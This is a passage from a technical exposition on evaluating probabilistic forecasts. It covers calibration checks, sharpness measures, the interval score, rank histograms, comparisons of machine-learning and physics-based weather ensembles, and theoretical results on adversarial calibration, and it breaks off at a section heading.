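The persistence method assumes that the wind speed will not change. To turn this into a predictive distribution, it applies its 19 most recent errors to the latest wind speed.

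The autoregressive method estimates the usual daily cycle from the previous 40 days and removes it. It then uses recent wind speeds at Stateline to predict what remains. The forecast is a normal distribution, with any probability below zero moved to a wind speed of zero.

The regime-switching space-time method (RST) also uses measurements from weather towers at two nearby sites, Goodnoe Hills and Kennewick. It sorts the weather into a few regimes and uses a separate formula for each, fitted to the previous 45 days. Its distributions can become wider or narrower as conditions change.

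| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Average width of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 2.63 m/s | 89.2% | 7.51 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 2.74 m/s | 90.4% | 6.55 m/s | 1.12 m/s |
| RST | 51.2% | 2.20 m/s | 88.4% | 5.31 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

Ranking the methods only by the coverage of their 90% intervals puts the autoregressive method first and RST last. Using the 50% intervals instead puts persistence, which assumes the wind won't change, first and the autoregressive method last. The PIT histograms looked flat for both persistence and RST. None of these checks gives a reason to prefer RST to persistence.

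RST's 90% intervals were 29% narrower than those of persistence and 19% narrower than those of the autoregressive method, partly because they covered slightly fewer outcomes. If the forecast errors were roughly normal, widening RST's intervals by about 6% would raise their coverage to the autoregressive method's 90.4%, and they would still be 14% narrower than that method's intervals.

RST also had the best CRPS, and it scored better than the autoregressive method in all seven months. If the two methods were equally good and the months independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 128.

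Persistence has good coverage because its 90% interval runs essentially from the lowest to the highest of 19 values. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, the chance that it is neither the lowest nor the highest is 18/20, or 90%. Wind errors only roughly meet this condition, but coverage was still 89.2%. The same argument would apply to a much worse central forecast, whose larger errors would widen the intervals.

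*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) notes that conformal prediction algorithms can produce intervals that are calibrated by construction. When several methods guarantee the same coverage, a user has to choose between them on other grounds, such as width.

### Sharpness diagrams

The difficulty of forecasting the wind changes from hour to hour, so a well-informed forecaster's intervals should change width too. Because an average width does not show this variation, Gneiting and colleagues recommend a box plot of the widths, which they call a sharpness diagram, following a 2004 proposal by Bremnes. Their diagram shows the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the widths for each method and interval probability.

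Including more than one interval probability helps when comparing sharpness. At Stateline, persistence had narrower 50% intervals than the autoregressive method but wider 90% intervals.

The interval widths varied most for persistence and least for the autoregressive method, whose uncertainty estimate changed only as its 40-day window moved forward. The autoregressive method therefore missed rapid changes in how predictable the wind was. This fault also showed in its PIT values, which were correlated for up to five hours.

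Persistence had the most variable interval widths and the worst CRPS, so variation in width does not by itself make a forecast better. Nineteen errors are a small sample, so much of that variation may have been noise. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, reports the variation in a model's confidence separately from its sharpness and warns that neither is a proper scoring rule.

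A forecaster who knows less can even issue narrower intervals on average. Suppose a quantity is always centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the remaining day. An informed forecaster knows each day's standard deviation in advance and issues the correct normal distribution. An uninformed forecaster issues the same distribution every day, the one that describes all days combined.

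| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval on calm days | Width on volatile days | Average width | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3.29 | 32.9 | 6.25 | 90% |
| Uninformed | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 90% |

The uninformed forecaster's intervals are narrower on average because they miss most outcomes on volatile days. They contain about 98% of outcomes on calm days and 18% on volatile ones. A sharpness diagram would show that the informed forecaster's intervals have a median width of only 3.29 and that a few of them are very wide.

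Both forecasters are auto-calibrated. No auto-calibrated forecaster can have a lower average variance than the ideal one, but this example shows that one can have narrower intervals on average. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* credits this finding to Alexander Jordan, whose paper *On Sharpness Diagrams* was accepted for *Towards Trustworthy Predictions* (2026), a workshop on calibration.

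### The interval score

An evaluator who rewarded only narrowness would encourage forecasters to always give zero-width intervals. Rewarding only coverage also fails, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather could achieve 90% coverage by giving an enormous interval on nine days out of ten and a zero-width interval on the tenth.

The Brier score for the event "the temperature falls inside the interval" is also unsuitable for judging whose intervals are more useful when forecasters choose their own. In Denver, the climatological 5-degree intervals scored better than the forecasters' own, by 0.15 to 0.23. Murphy and Winkler attribute this to the climatological intervals' low average probability, 23%, because Brier scores tend to be low for rare events.

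The interval score solves this problem by adding a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from l to u with stated probability 1 − α, and an outcome y, it is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance from y to the interval.

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval, and lower scores are better. *Evaluating a prediction interval*, a software tutorial, calls this the Winkler score.

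For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and each unit of distance between the interval and an outcome outside it adds 20 to the score. Suppose the outcome is 12. The interval [5, 15] contains it and scores 10, its width. The interval [8, 11] is only 3 wide but misses by 1, so it scores 3 + 20 × 1 = 23. If the outcome had been 10, the narrower interval would have had the better score, 3 against 10, so evaluators average the score over many forecasts. If the widths stay the same and the wider interval never misses, the narrower one has the better average score only if its average miss, counting hits as zero, is below 7/20 = 0.35.

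The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end u by a small amount d. This adds d to the width but saves (2/α)d whenever the outcome is above the interval, so the expected change in the score is

d − (2/α)d × P(Y > u).

This is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2, so the best upper end for a 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of a higher outcome. By the same reasoning, the best lower end leaves a 5% chance of a lower one. Forecasters therefore get their lowest expected score by stating the central 90% interval they believe in.

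The ideal and climatological forecasters from the simulation in the 2007 paper illustrate the effect. Their expected scores for 90% intervals are listed here, with two altered versions of the ideal forecaster's interval:

| Interval | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 90% | 4.13 |
| Ideal, at half the width | 1.64 | 59% | 6.27 |
| Ideal, at double the width | 6.58 | 99.9% | 6.59 |
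| Climatological | 4.65 | 90% | 5.83 |

A perfectly informed forecaster who halves the width of their intervals scores worse than a climatological one. In the example with calm and volatile days, the informed forecaster's expected score is 7.8 and the uninformed forecaster's is 16.5, although the uninformed forecaster's intervals are narrower on average.

*Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) compares models that predict the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism. The sharpest model, a random forest, was poorly calibrated, so its narrow intervals overstated the certainty of its predictions.

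Aiming for narrower intervals can still make sense. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) trained neural networks to correct weather forecasts, with a penalty for interval width in the training objective. The intervals became significantly narrower and the CRPS improved. The better CRPS is stronger evidence of improvement than the narrower intervals, because the CRPS also penalises overconfidence.

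Evaluators often report coverage and interval width as well as a combined score. *UQ-SHRED* (2026), which estimates quantities such as sea-surface temperature from a few sensors, uses coverage, average width, the interval score and the CRPS. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) measures sharpness by average interval width, alongside calibration checks and proper scores.

### Four measures of sharpness

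Interval width is the distance between two quantiles, so it does not depend on how the probability is distributed between them, whereas variance depends on the whole distribution and gives extra weight to values far from the mean.

Entropy measures how evenly a forecaster has spread the probability over the possible outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

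in bits. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The distance between outcomes makes no difference.

*A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, by Pekka Syrjänen, proposes another measure that ignores distance. It adapts the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, to measure inequality between probabilities. With the probabilities sorted from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍ₙ₎, the measure is

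S = Σ (2j − n − 1) p₍ⱼ₎ / (n − 1).

S ranges from 0, when all outcomes are equally likely, to 1, when one is certain. With four possible outcomes, the weights from the smallest probability to the largest are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. If a forecaster rules out some of the n outcomes and treats the rest as equally likely, S is the number ruled out divided by n − 1, so ruling out two of four gives 2/3.

A sharper forecast has a lower width, variance or entropy, or a higher value on the Gini-based measure. These four measures can rank the same forecasts differently.

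| Forecast | Probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Width of 80% interval | Variance | Entropy | Gini-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 3 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Two distant peaks | 50%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Two neighbours | 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One main value | 0%, 5%, 27%, 68% | 1 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.75 |

A forecaster who is sure that a storm will either hit a wind farm or miss it completely might issue the forecast with two distant peaks. This forecast is less sharp than the even one by variance and equally sharp by interval width. It is clearly sharper by entropy and the Gini-based measure, because it rules out half of the possible values. It is also exactly as sharp as the forecast with two neighbouring values by those last two measures.

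Entropy and the Gini-based measure rank the last two forecasts differently. The last one has higher entropy because it gives a small probability to a third value, but it is sharper by the Gini-based measure because it puts more of the probability on a single value.

Syrjänen found similar differences in real wind forecasts, which give a joint distribution for the two components of the wind. The Gini-based measure, entropy and a measure of spread related to variance agreed closely one day ahead but differed at longer range, where the ensembles could split into separate groups. Two forecasts made five days ahead had almost the same spread but scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the Gini-based measure.

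Under the Gini-based measure, an auto-calibrated forecaster with more information is always at least as sharp on average as one with less, so the measure avoids the flaw that Jordan found in interval width. However, for a continuous quantity the evaluator has to choose a limited range of possible values, and the score depends on that choice. Narrowing a wind forecast from 4 to 2 m/s in each component raises the score from 0.84 to 0.96 when each component's range is 10 m/s, but only from 0.9936 to 0.9984 when it is 50 m/s. Entropy has a similar drawback, since its value for a continuous quantity depends on the units.

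None of these measures shows whether a forecast is centred in the right place. *An Interval-Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2026) notes, for example, that normal distributions with equal variances but different medians have intervals of the same width at every level. It adds that two different distributions can have identical interval widths at every level even when they share a median.

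Each proper score has its own measure of spread for auto-calibrated forecasts, so the choice of score can determine the choice of measure. The measure is the variance for the squared error of the mean and the entropy for the logarithmic score. For the CRPS, it is half the average distance between two values drawn independently from the forecast. This is 0.75 for the forecast with two distant peaks and 0.625 for the even one, so the two-peaked forecast is less sharp for a user who judges forecasters by the CRPS.

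## Weather ensembles: flat histograms that hide errors

Weather services usually get their predictive distributions from an ensemble, a set of model runs, called members, from slightly different starting points. As in the rain forecasts for Niamey, the probability of an event is the share of members in which it happens, so if 15 of 50 members are above 30 degrees, the forecast probability of that event is 30%. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, repeat this count for 41 temperature thresholds from −10 to 30 degrees, which closely approximates a full predictive distribution.

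### Rank histograms and the spread-error check

To build a rank histogram, an evaluator sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the observation falls among them. Members of 14, 16, 17 and 20 degrees leave five possible places, counting the two ends, and an observation of 18 falls in the fourth. If the observation behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to fall in any place, so the bars should be level over many forecasts. With 50 members, each of the 51 bars should contain about 2% of the observations. Evaluators read the shapes as they would those of a PIT histogram.

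The spread-error check compares the average variance of the members with the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. Suppose that on each occasion the n members and the true value are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². The average squared distance from the centre of that distribution is σ² for the true value and σ²/n for the ensemble mean. The expected squared distance between the two is therefore

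σ² + σ²/n = σ²(n + 1)/n.

For an ensemble of n members, the error should be (n + 1)/n times the ensemble variance, which is 1.05 times for 20 members and 1.02 times for 50. Many evaluators report the spread-skill ratio, which is the square root of (variance / error). They usually call the ensemble underdispersed, or too narrow, if this ratio is below 1.

A constant bias distorts this check. An ensemble that is always 1 degree too warm has an extra 1 square degree of mean squared error, so it looks too narrow even if its spread is right. Errors in the observations have the same effect, and evaluators can correct for them by subtracting an estimate of their variance from the mean squared error.

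### Why small ensembles look overconfident

An ensemble with few members can pass both checks and still give overconfident probabilities. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% every day, and each of five members independently has a 30% chance of rain. On 17% of days, no member has rain, so the forecast is 0%. On another 16% of days, at least three members have rain, so the forecast is 60% or more. The forecasts differ only because of sampling noise, so it rains on 30% of the days in each group and the reliability curve is horizontal.

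The effect is weaker when the true chance of rain varies from day to day. If that chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and k of n members have rain, the observed frequency of rain is (k + 1)/(n + 2). When no member has rain, that frequency is 14% with five members and 2% with 50. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, note that small ensembles tilt the curve most when predictability is low.

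### Three conditions for reliability

Dirkson and Buehner, who work at Canada's environment ministry, examined whether the rank histogram and the spread-error check can establish that an ensemble is reliable. By reliable they mean that the truth is statistically interchangeable with any member. For means, variances and correlations, this requires three conditions at each location and lead time:

mean: μ_x = μ_y
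variance: σ_x² = σ_y²
predictability: r = R.

Here x is any one member and y is the truth. The means and variances are over all occasions, so σ_x² measures how much a member varies from one occasion to the next, rather than the spread of the members on one occasion. r is the correlation between two members, and R is the correlation between a member and the truth.

Let C_xx be the covariance between two members and C_xy the covariance between a member and the truth. The expected ensemble variance is σ_x² − C_xx, because variation that the members share does not spread them apart. For a very large ensemble, the expected squared error of the mean is

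C_xx + σ_y² − 2C_xy + (μ_x − μ_y)².

Subtracting the error from the ensemble variance gives

spread − error = −(μ_x − μ_y)² + (σ_x² − σ_y²) − 2(C_xx − C_xy).

The same equation holds for smaller ensembles if the evaluator first multiplies the ensemble variance by (n + 1)/n. All three terms are zero for a reliable ensemble, but nonzero terms can also cancel and sum to zero.

### Three simulated ensembles

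Dirkson and Buehner simulated three ensembles in which the terms cancel, each with 50 members and 100,000 occasions. All quantities are normally distributed, the truth has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and R is 0.9.

| Experiment | Mean of members | Variance σ_x² | C_xx | C_xy | Three terms of the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.09 + 0.09 + 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 3.30 | 1.80 | 0 + 3 − 3 |
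| 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 − 0.4 + 0.4 |

All three ensembles pass the spread-error check, but the first has a rank histogram with a slope and a hump, which indicates a problem. The second and third have flat rank histograms, so they pass both checks.

The second ensemble's variance is four times the true one, so its flat histogram needs explaining. Each member can be written as a signal that all members share, with a variance of 3.3, plus its own noise, with a variance of 0.7. The distance between the truth and the signal has a variance of

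1 + 3.3 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.7,

which is the same as for a member. Over all occasions, the truth is therefore scattered around the signal exactly as the members are, and every rank is equally common.

On any one occasion, however, the truth's rank is largely predictable from the signal. The signal varies too much, and the best estimate of the truth is 1.8/3.3, or 55%, of the signal. When the signal is near 0, the truth is close to it and falls among the middle members. When the signal is 3, the truth averages 1.6, which is lower than about 95% of the members. The histogram is flat only because it combines these situations.

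Reliability diagrams show the fault, especially for extremes. The truth exceeds 1.64 5% of the time, but members of the second ensemble exceed it 20.5% of the time, so the average forecast probability is about four times the true frequency. In the third experiment, the members vary too little and exceed 1.64 only 1.7% of the time, so the average forecast probability is about a third of the true frequency. A marginal calibration plot would also show both faults.

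When Dirkson and Buehner varied the members' standard deviation from a quarter to four times the true value, they found a range of unreliable ensembles that passed both checks. The reliability part of the CRPS, calculated by a common method for ensembles, was also close to zero for these.

### Adding spread to an ensemble that needs less

A failed check can also mislead. In another simulation, the members again have four times the true variance, but r and R are both 0.9. The ensemble variance is 0.4 and the squared error is about 1.0, so the rank histogram has a U shape and the ensemble looks too narrow. There are two ways to make the histogram flat:

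| Version | Variance σ_x² | Ensemble variance | Squared error of the mean | Rank histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | U-shaped |
| Every member halved | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Flat |
| Random noise added to members | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Flat |

Halving every member meets all three conditions and narrows the ensemble. Adding noise, a standard remedy for a narrow ensemble, increases the excess variance. Both corrected versions pass the rank histogram and spread-error checks, although one has ten times the ensemble variance of the other. This matters because, according to Dirkson and Buehner, weather centres often tune and monitor their ensembles by the spread-error check alone.

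### The Canadian forecasts and a proposed diagnostic

Dirkson and Buehner found the same kind of cancellation in Canada's 20-member operational global ensemble. They examined five-day temperature forecasts for North America from 12 July to 12 September, at a pressure level roughly 750 metres above the sea. They used the weather service's analysis, its best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, as the truth.

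In a large part of the south-eastern United States, the forecasts usually varied substantially more than the analysis. The covariance term offset this excess, so once the average warm bias was removed, spread matched error and the rank histogram was roughly flat. The reliability diagram still showed that the ensemble overstated the chance of temperatures above the 95th percentile. Two months of forecasts cannot establish how common the problem is, but the variance and covariance errors also tended to have the same sign, as they must to cancel, in other regions and for other weather variables.

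They propose that evaluators report the three differences, μ_x − μ_y, σ_x² − σ_y² and r − R, separately for each location and lead time. For the second simulated ensemble these are 0, 3 and about −0.07, so the excess variance is obvious.

This diagnostic uses only means, variances and correlations, which fully describe normal distributions but can miss errors in a skewed quantity such as rainfall. The three differences also do not measure sharpness. An ensemble of 50 temperatures picked at random from the local climate record meets all three conditions, with r and R both equal to zero.

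### Stratified checks

The rank histogram and the spread-error check pool all occasions, so errors in one forecast situation can offset errors in another. A stratified check sorts the occasions into groups and tests each group separately. A reliability diagram does this by grouping occasions by forecast probability, which is why it revealed the errors in the simulated ensembles.

The errors an evaluator can find depend on how the forecasts are grouped. Separate histograms for wide and narrow forecasts reveal the errors of Hamill's forecaster, but they would not reveal those of the second simulated ensemble, because its spread is essentially the same on every occasion. Grouping that ensemble's forecasts by how far the ensemble mean is from normal would reveal its errors. Dirkson and Buehner credit Bishop and Shanley with demonstrating this in 2008 for another ensemble with too much variance.

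Another version groups forecasts by their spread and compares spread with error in each group. *Xaurora* (2026), which presents a machine-learning weather model, includes this check because an overall spread-skill ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the spread is larger where the errors are larger. Multiplying every forecast's spread by the same number can correct the overall ratio, but it does not change where the spread is larger or smaller.

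Evaluators have to form the groups using only information that was available before the outcome. If they keep only the days with record heat, even an ideal forecaster will seem to have forecast too low, because nobody could have known in advance which days would fall in the upper part of the distribution.

Stratifying also reduces the sample for each test. With 20 members and 1,000 independent forecasts, each of the 21 bars should contain about 48 observations, and chance moves a bar by about 14% of its height. Dividing the record into five equal groups leaves fewer than ten observations per bar and raises the chance variation to 32%. An evaluator can merge neighbouring bars to reduce the noise, but the histogram then shows less detail. More groups also mean more tests, so some will fail by chance.

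Weather on neighbouring days is related, so the noise in a histogram is often larger than it would be if the days were independent. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (2018) develops a test of flatness that allows for correlated ranks, and mentions stratified histograms as a desirable extension.

### Machine-learning models and wind forecasts

Machine-learning weather models learn from past weather data instead of solving the equations of physics. A difference in score between one of them and a physics-based model could come from calibration, the information in the forecasts, or both. One way to separate these causes is to recalibrate both models' forecasts and see how much of the difference remains. If the recalibrated forecasts are equally well calibrated, the ones that score better are sharper, and their extra sharpness is justified. *Suitable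 Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026), a study of rainfall over Africa, treats this separation as central to a fair comparison, because the two kinds of model differ in calibration in ways that are partly unknown.

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* compares two 50-member ensembles that ECMWF runs side by side, the physics-based IFS and the machine-learning AIFS. The scores cover wind speed forecasts up to 15 days ahead at 9,246 stations from 13 September to 30 November 2025.

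Before correction, the AIFS's CRPS was about 4% worse than the IFS's. Both ensembles were much too narrow, with U-shaped rank histograms, and the AIFS was the worse calibrated of the two. The researchers then corrected both with EMOS, the method also used to correct the Niamey rain forecasts, fitting it separately at each station to the previous 60 days. Afterwards they had almost identical rank histograms and coverage, and most of the difference in CRPS disappeared, though the IFS kept a significant advantage for the first four days and on day 15. Most of the original gap was therefore due to calibration. At short range, a small part of it came from the IFS's sharper forecasts, since its corrected intervals were slightly narrower there.

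The correction also shows how much information miscalibration can hide. Both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than a climatological forecast made from the station's latest 50 observations, but the corrected forecasts were significantly better than climatology up to day 11.

A second correction method, quantile regression, produced flatter rank histograms than EMOS and better coverage. But EMOS had the better CRPS for the first week, significantly so for the first three or four days. The researchers suggest that this is because EMOS has few enough parameters to be fitted to each station separately, while quantile regression had to be fitted to data pooled within groups of stations. A user who wanted the best CRPS a day ahead would have picked the wrong method by comparing rank histograms.

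Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used Murphy's split of the Brier score to compare the AIFS with the Met Office's high-resolution ensemble for British temperatures between November 2024 and January 2025. The Met Office ensemble had better reliability for the first four days and generally better resolution, but the AIFS overtook it by day five at most thresholds. A blend weighted 80% toward the better model and 20% toward the other had higher resolution than either model at every lead time. Its reliability was only about as good as the better model's, so its improvement over that model came almost entirely from resolution.

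### Record heat

Researchers have disagreed about whether machine-learning models can forecast extremes as well as physics-based ones. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement to the choice of score. They compared single-value forecasts for 2022 from three machine-learning models and HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based run.

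HRES missed 47% of heat records, compared with 73% for Aurora, one of the machine-learning models. But 65% of the records that HRES predicted did not happen, compared with 29% for Aurora. If an evaluator scores only the occasions when a record occurred, false alarms do not count and HRES generally ranks first. At longer lead times, HRES did considerably worse than the other models on a squared-error score that covers all occasions but counts only errors involving values beyond the record.

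Dividing this second score into miscalibration and discrimination showed that the models' scores differed mostly because of miscalibration. All four had roughly the same discrimination, although Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model, was consistently a little behind. Under this score, however, a forecast is calibrated if it matches the average outcome. The machine-learning models are designed to produce something close to that, while HRES describes one possible course of the weather, so the score arguably favours the machine-learning models.

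Ensembles avoid this difficulty because they all aim to give a full distribution. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two machine-learning ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022. WeatherGen is an operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext2 is a newer model. A heat record was a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. Improvements in the table are relative to the uncorrected IFS for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

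| Ensemble | Better CRPS, all temperatures | Better Brier score, records | Records observed per record forecast | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| IFS with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 25% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The uncorrected IFS ensemble was too narrow, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times, and it forecast too few records. Correcting it with EMOS improved its CRPS by 14%, so across all temperatures, better calibration could account for most of WeatherGen's advantage over the IFS and a little over half of WeatherNext2's. WeatherNext2's CRPS was still about 13% better than the corrected IFS's. Both WeatherNext2 and the corrected IFS looked well calibrated overall, so most of this advantage probably came from better information.

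The answer is less clear for records. EMOS predicted too many of them, probably because its normal distributions gave too much probability to extreme heat, so part of the machine-learning models' remaining advantage could still be due to calibration. A low miss rate is weak evidence of skill. EMOS missed about as few records as WeatherNext2 (last column), but its wide distributions worsened its Brier score.

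Wessel and colleagues also checked calibration after stratifying the forecasts by spread. The corrected IFS and both machine-learning models were well calibrated at most levels of spread, but WeatherGen's forecasts were slightly too narrow when it predicted large spreads. For extremes, they checked tail calibration, which requires that the event happens as often as forecast and that the forecast distribution of its intensity is right when it does happen. Both machine-learning models did well on both.

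These results depend partly on which data set is used for the outcomes. The main comparison used ECMWF's operational analysis. Against ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, both machine-learning ensembles became strongly underdispersed, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The two data sets often disagree about where records occurred. Of the 795,818 records in the operational analysis, only 317,268 were also records in ERA5. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the main result, but the advantage was smaller. WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for records three days ahead by 10%, compared with 24% in the main comparison.

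### Thunderstorms and seasonal forecasts

Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, present StormScope, a model that learns from satellite, radar and lightning data. They compared it with WoFS, an American physics-based system, on 929 forecasts from March to August 2025. Half an hour ahead, single StormScope forecasts caught 75% of strong radar echoes, compared with 47% for WoFS, and 75% of the echoes StormScope predicted occurred, compared with 55% for WoFS. Predicting more storms usually catches more of them but also raises more false alarms, so StormScope's improvement on both measures suggests that it had better information about where storms would be.

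Both ensembles overstated the chance of strong echoes, but StormScope was better calibrated, with a reliability curve closer to the diagonal at every probability. Its ensemble became increasingly too narrow at longer lead times, and most of its advantage was gone by three hours.

In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2025) ran GenCast for four months from 1 November of each year from 2004 to 2024, although its developers had trained it for forecasts of up to about two weeks. GenCast does not predict the ocean, so the researchers supplied sea temperatures in two ways. For GenCast-Persisted, they assumed that November's departures from normal would last all winter. For GenCast-Forced, they used the observed temperatures, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. They compared both versions with SEAS5, ECMWF's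 physics-based seasonal system, using 20 members for each.

The reliability diagrams show forecasts that the winter temperature would be above the lowest third of its usual range. The table also gives the correlation between forecast and observed winter temperatures. This correlation measures the information in the forecasts, and a constant bias does not affect it.

| Forecast | Reliability diagram | Correlation, tropics | Correlation, northern extratropics | Correlation, southern extratropics |
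|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast-Persisted | Overconfident | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| SEAS5 | Closer to the diagonal | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| GenCast-Forced | Closest to the diagonal | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Supplying the real sea temperatures made the forecasts better calibrated and more informative, but the better diagram alone would not have shown that they were more informative. Antonio and colleagues suggest that GenCast-Persisted was overconfident because its sea temperatures lacked realistic variability. Having only 20 members would also make forecasts look somewhat overconfident, but SEAS5 had the same number, so ensemble size is unlikely to explain the difference between the two systems.

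## An adversary who picks the outcomes: passing a calibration test without knowledge

Forecasts do not affect the weather, but theorists have also studied a harsher setting in which an adversary who knows the forecaster's method chooses the outcomes. They have shown that someone who knows nothing about a subject can still pass a calibration check.

### Rain on alternate days

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, begin with a place where it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. Three forecasters could score as follows over an even number of days:

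| Forecaster | Odd days | Even days | Reliability term | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sees the pattern | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees it but is cautious | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution, so lower is better. As with Ana and Ben, a calibration check cannot distinguish the first two forecasters. The third fails the check despite being far more useful than the first.

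### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts with probabilities for every possible sequence of weather and updates them after each day's outcome. These probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, in which case nobody can combine bets the forecaster considers fair into a certain loss for the forecaster. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated.

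In Dawid's set-up, the forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. An evaluator selects days for a test, such as all days with a forecast near 30% or all days that follow a wet day. The selection may depend on anything the forecaster knew at the time, but not on the outcome. Let p_k be the share of wet days among those selected up to day k, and π_k the average forecast on them. If the selection never runs out of days, then

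p_k − π_k → 0

with probability 1, according to the forecaster's own beliefs.

The forecaster expects each error (the outcome minus the stated probability) to average zero, whatever happened before. The errors are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). After 10,000 days, that limit is half a percentage point.

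The theorem describes the forecaster's beliefs and does not guarantee actual calibration. In a comment published with the article, Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure it will rain on all odd-numbered days and no even-numbered ones is coherent, though in most places the weather would soon prove them wrong. The theorem also depends on the daily feedback, because a coherent forecaster who does not learn the earlier outcomes does not always expect to be calibrated (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982, *A subjectivist view of calibration*).

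Suppose 80% of daily temperatures over many years turn out higher than the medians a forecaster gave for them. A coherent forecaster must treat this as an extraordinary coincidence, because the theorem gives lasting miscalibration a probability of zero. Adjusting future forecasts to correct it would be incoherent. Dawid was troubled by this and thought forecasters should adjust anyway, just as doctors would modify a diagnostic program whose predictions kept failing. Kadane disagreed, because no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run, and the forecaster's original probabilities already included a response to every possible record.

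### Rain whenever the forecast is below 50%

Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that a coherent forecaster could account for past errors well enough never to be miscalibrated. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that this is impossible. In Oakes's example, the true chance of rain is x + ½ when the stated probability x is at most ½, and 1 − x when x is larger, so it never equals x. For example, rain follows 80% of the 30% forecasts and 30% of the 70% forecasts.

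In a simpler version without randomness, it rains exactly when the stated probability is below 50%. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, credits this argument to Oakes and to Dawid's published comment on Oakes's article. The observed frequency of rain is 100% for forecasts below 50% and 0% for the rest, so every point on the reliability diagram is at least 50 percentage points from the diagonal.

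This rule works against any deterministic forecaster. A deterministic method turns the past record into one number, so an adversary who knows the method can work out tomorrow's forecast. Learning from past errors doesn't help the forecaster, because the adversary can work out the corrected forecast too.

Dawid illustrates the rule with a Bayesian who believes that the chance of rain is the same every day and initially considers all values of that chance equally likely. After r wet days out of n, this forecaster gives rain the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2).

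| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 50% | 33% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Weather | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain | Dry | Rain |

The adversary's rule produces rain on alternate days, and the forecasts settle near 50%. An evaluator who put all forecasts between 40% and 60% in one bin would find rain on about half of those days and see nothing wrong. An evaluator who separated the forecasts below 50% from the rest would find that it rained after every forecast below 50% and after none of the others.

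Belot also shows that such failures extend beyond a few contrived sequences. Suppose two people take turns writing stretches of an endless weather record. Whatever the first writes, the second can follow the adversary's rule for long enough to push the average error, on either the high or the low forecasts, past 25 percentage points again. Topologists call a property typical if the second person can always bring it about in this way, so miscalibration is typical for every deterministic forecaster, including coherent Bayesians who are certain that it will not happen to them.

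### A forecaster who randomises

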